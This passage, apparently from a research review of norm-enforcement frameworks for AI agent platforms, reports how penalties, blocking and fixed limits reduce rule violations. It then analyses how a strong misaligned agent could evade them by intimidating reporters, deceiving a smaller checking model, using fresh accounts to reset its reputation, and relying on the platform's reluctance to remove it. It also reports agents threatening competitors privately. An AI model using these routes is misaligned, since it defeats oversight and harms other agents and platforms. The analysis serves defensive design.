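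In the main experiments, which covered two games and 324 combinations of conditions, the framework reduced violations in 96% of the combinations. The median reduction was 11.9%, with almost no change in the agents' total rewards. When some agents turned hostile partway through, the framework typically took 71 of the 2,000 steps to detect the change. With a tenth of the agents hostile, the agent it ranked as most responsible was the right one 97% of the time.

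Violations were still very common. In one of the games, agents requested shares of a limited resource, and taking close to the maximum counted as a violation. The table shows the violation rate under standard conditions with no hostile agents.

| Agents | No framework | Penalties only | Blocking only | Full framework | Fixed limit on every agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 0% |
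| 50 | 75.4% | 75.4% | 62.7% | 62.6% | 0% |
| 100 | 70.6% | 70.8% | 63.0% | 63.4% | 0% |

Penalties alone had no effect, and blocking accounted for all of the improvement. These results contradict Alqithami's conclusion that local penalties are enough to control violations. The benefit also shrank in larger groups. With 500 agents, the framework reduced violations by only 1.5% when no agents were hostile and 4.1% when 5% were.

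The fixed limit prevented every agent from taking too much, which eliminated violations by design, and total rewards were higher than under the full framework. Alqithami treats it as an ideal to compare against, but a platform that controls access to a resource could often impose such a limit. In SovSim, limiting the strongest agent also protected the shared pool better than leaving that agent unrestricted. Limits are less useful for rules such as "do not deceive customers", where the platform cannot easily recognise a violation in advance.

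Alqithami also proves that violations stay below a certain rate, but the proof assumes the penalty outweighs whatever a hostile agent can gain, so it does not cover an agent that goes unpunished. Blocking does not depend on the size of a penalty, but it requires access to the agent's decisions. A platform that hosts agents from other companies may not have that access, and the company behind the strongest agent may be the best placed to refuse it.

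### If the accused agent is the strongest

Nobody appears to have tested these mechanisms on an agent much stronger than the rest. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, the platform can remove anyone, and the misaligned agents are no stronger than the compliant ones. A strong agent could weaken the mechanisms in several ways.

A strong agent might frighten others out of reporting its violations. The simulations give agents some protection, because the platform does not reveal who filed a report. But if only one or two agents could have seen a violation, the violator can guess who reported it. Ye and Steinhardt observed a few misaligned agents using private messages to threaten competitors, though these agents had no special power to carry out their threats.

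A strong agent might also deceive the model that checks reports. That model had 0.6 billion parameters, while the agents it judged had 80 billion. It was given only the agents' actions, not their reasoning. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could target the checker directly, but none of their agents were set up to do this. A platform could send reports about its most capable agents to a larger model, at greater expense.

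An agent with enough resources could run many accounts. Lowering one account's reputation to 0.13 achieves little if its owner can open another that starts at 0.67. The platform could start newcomers at 0.2, but then it would take four reports from honest newcomers to trigger a check. Tying each account to a verified operator would be better, since the operator's record could carry over to any new account.

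Finally, the platform might not want to remove an agent that brings in much of its business. Even accurate reports that the agent broke the rule would then lead to no sanction. In the three environments, the other agents could do nothing more, because they had no way to fine an agent or refuse to deal with it themselves.
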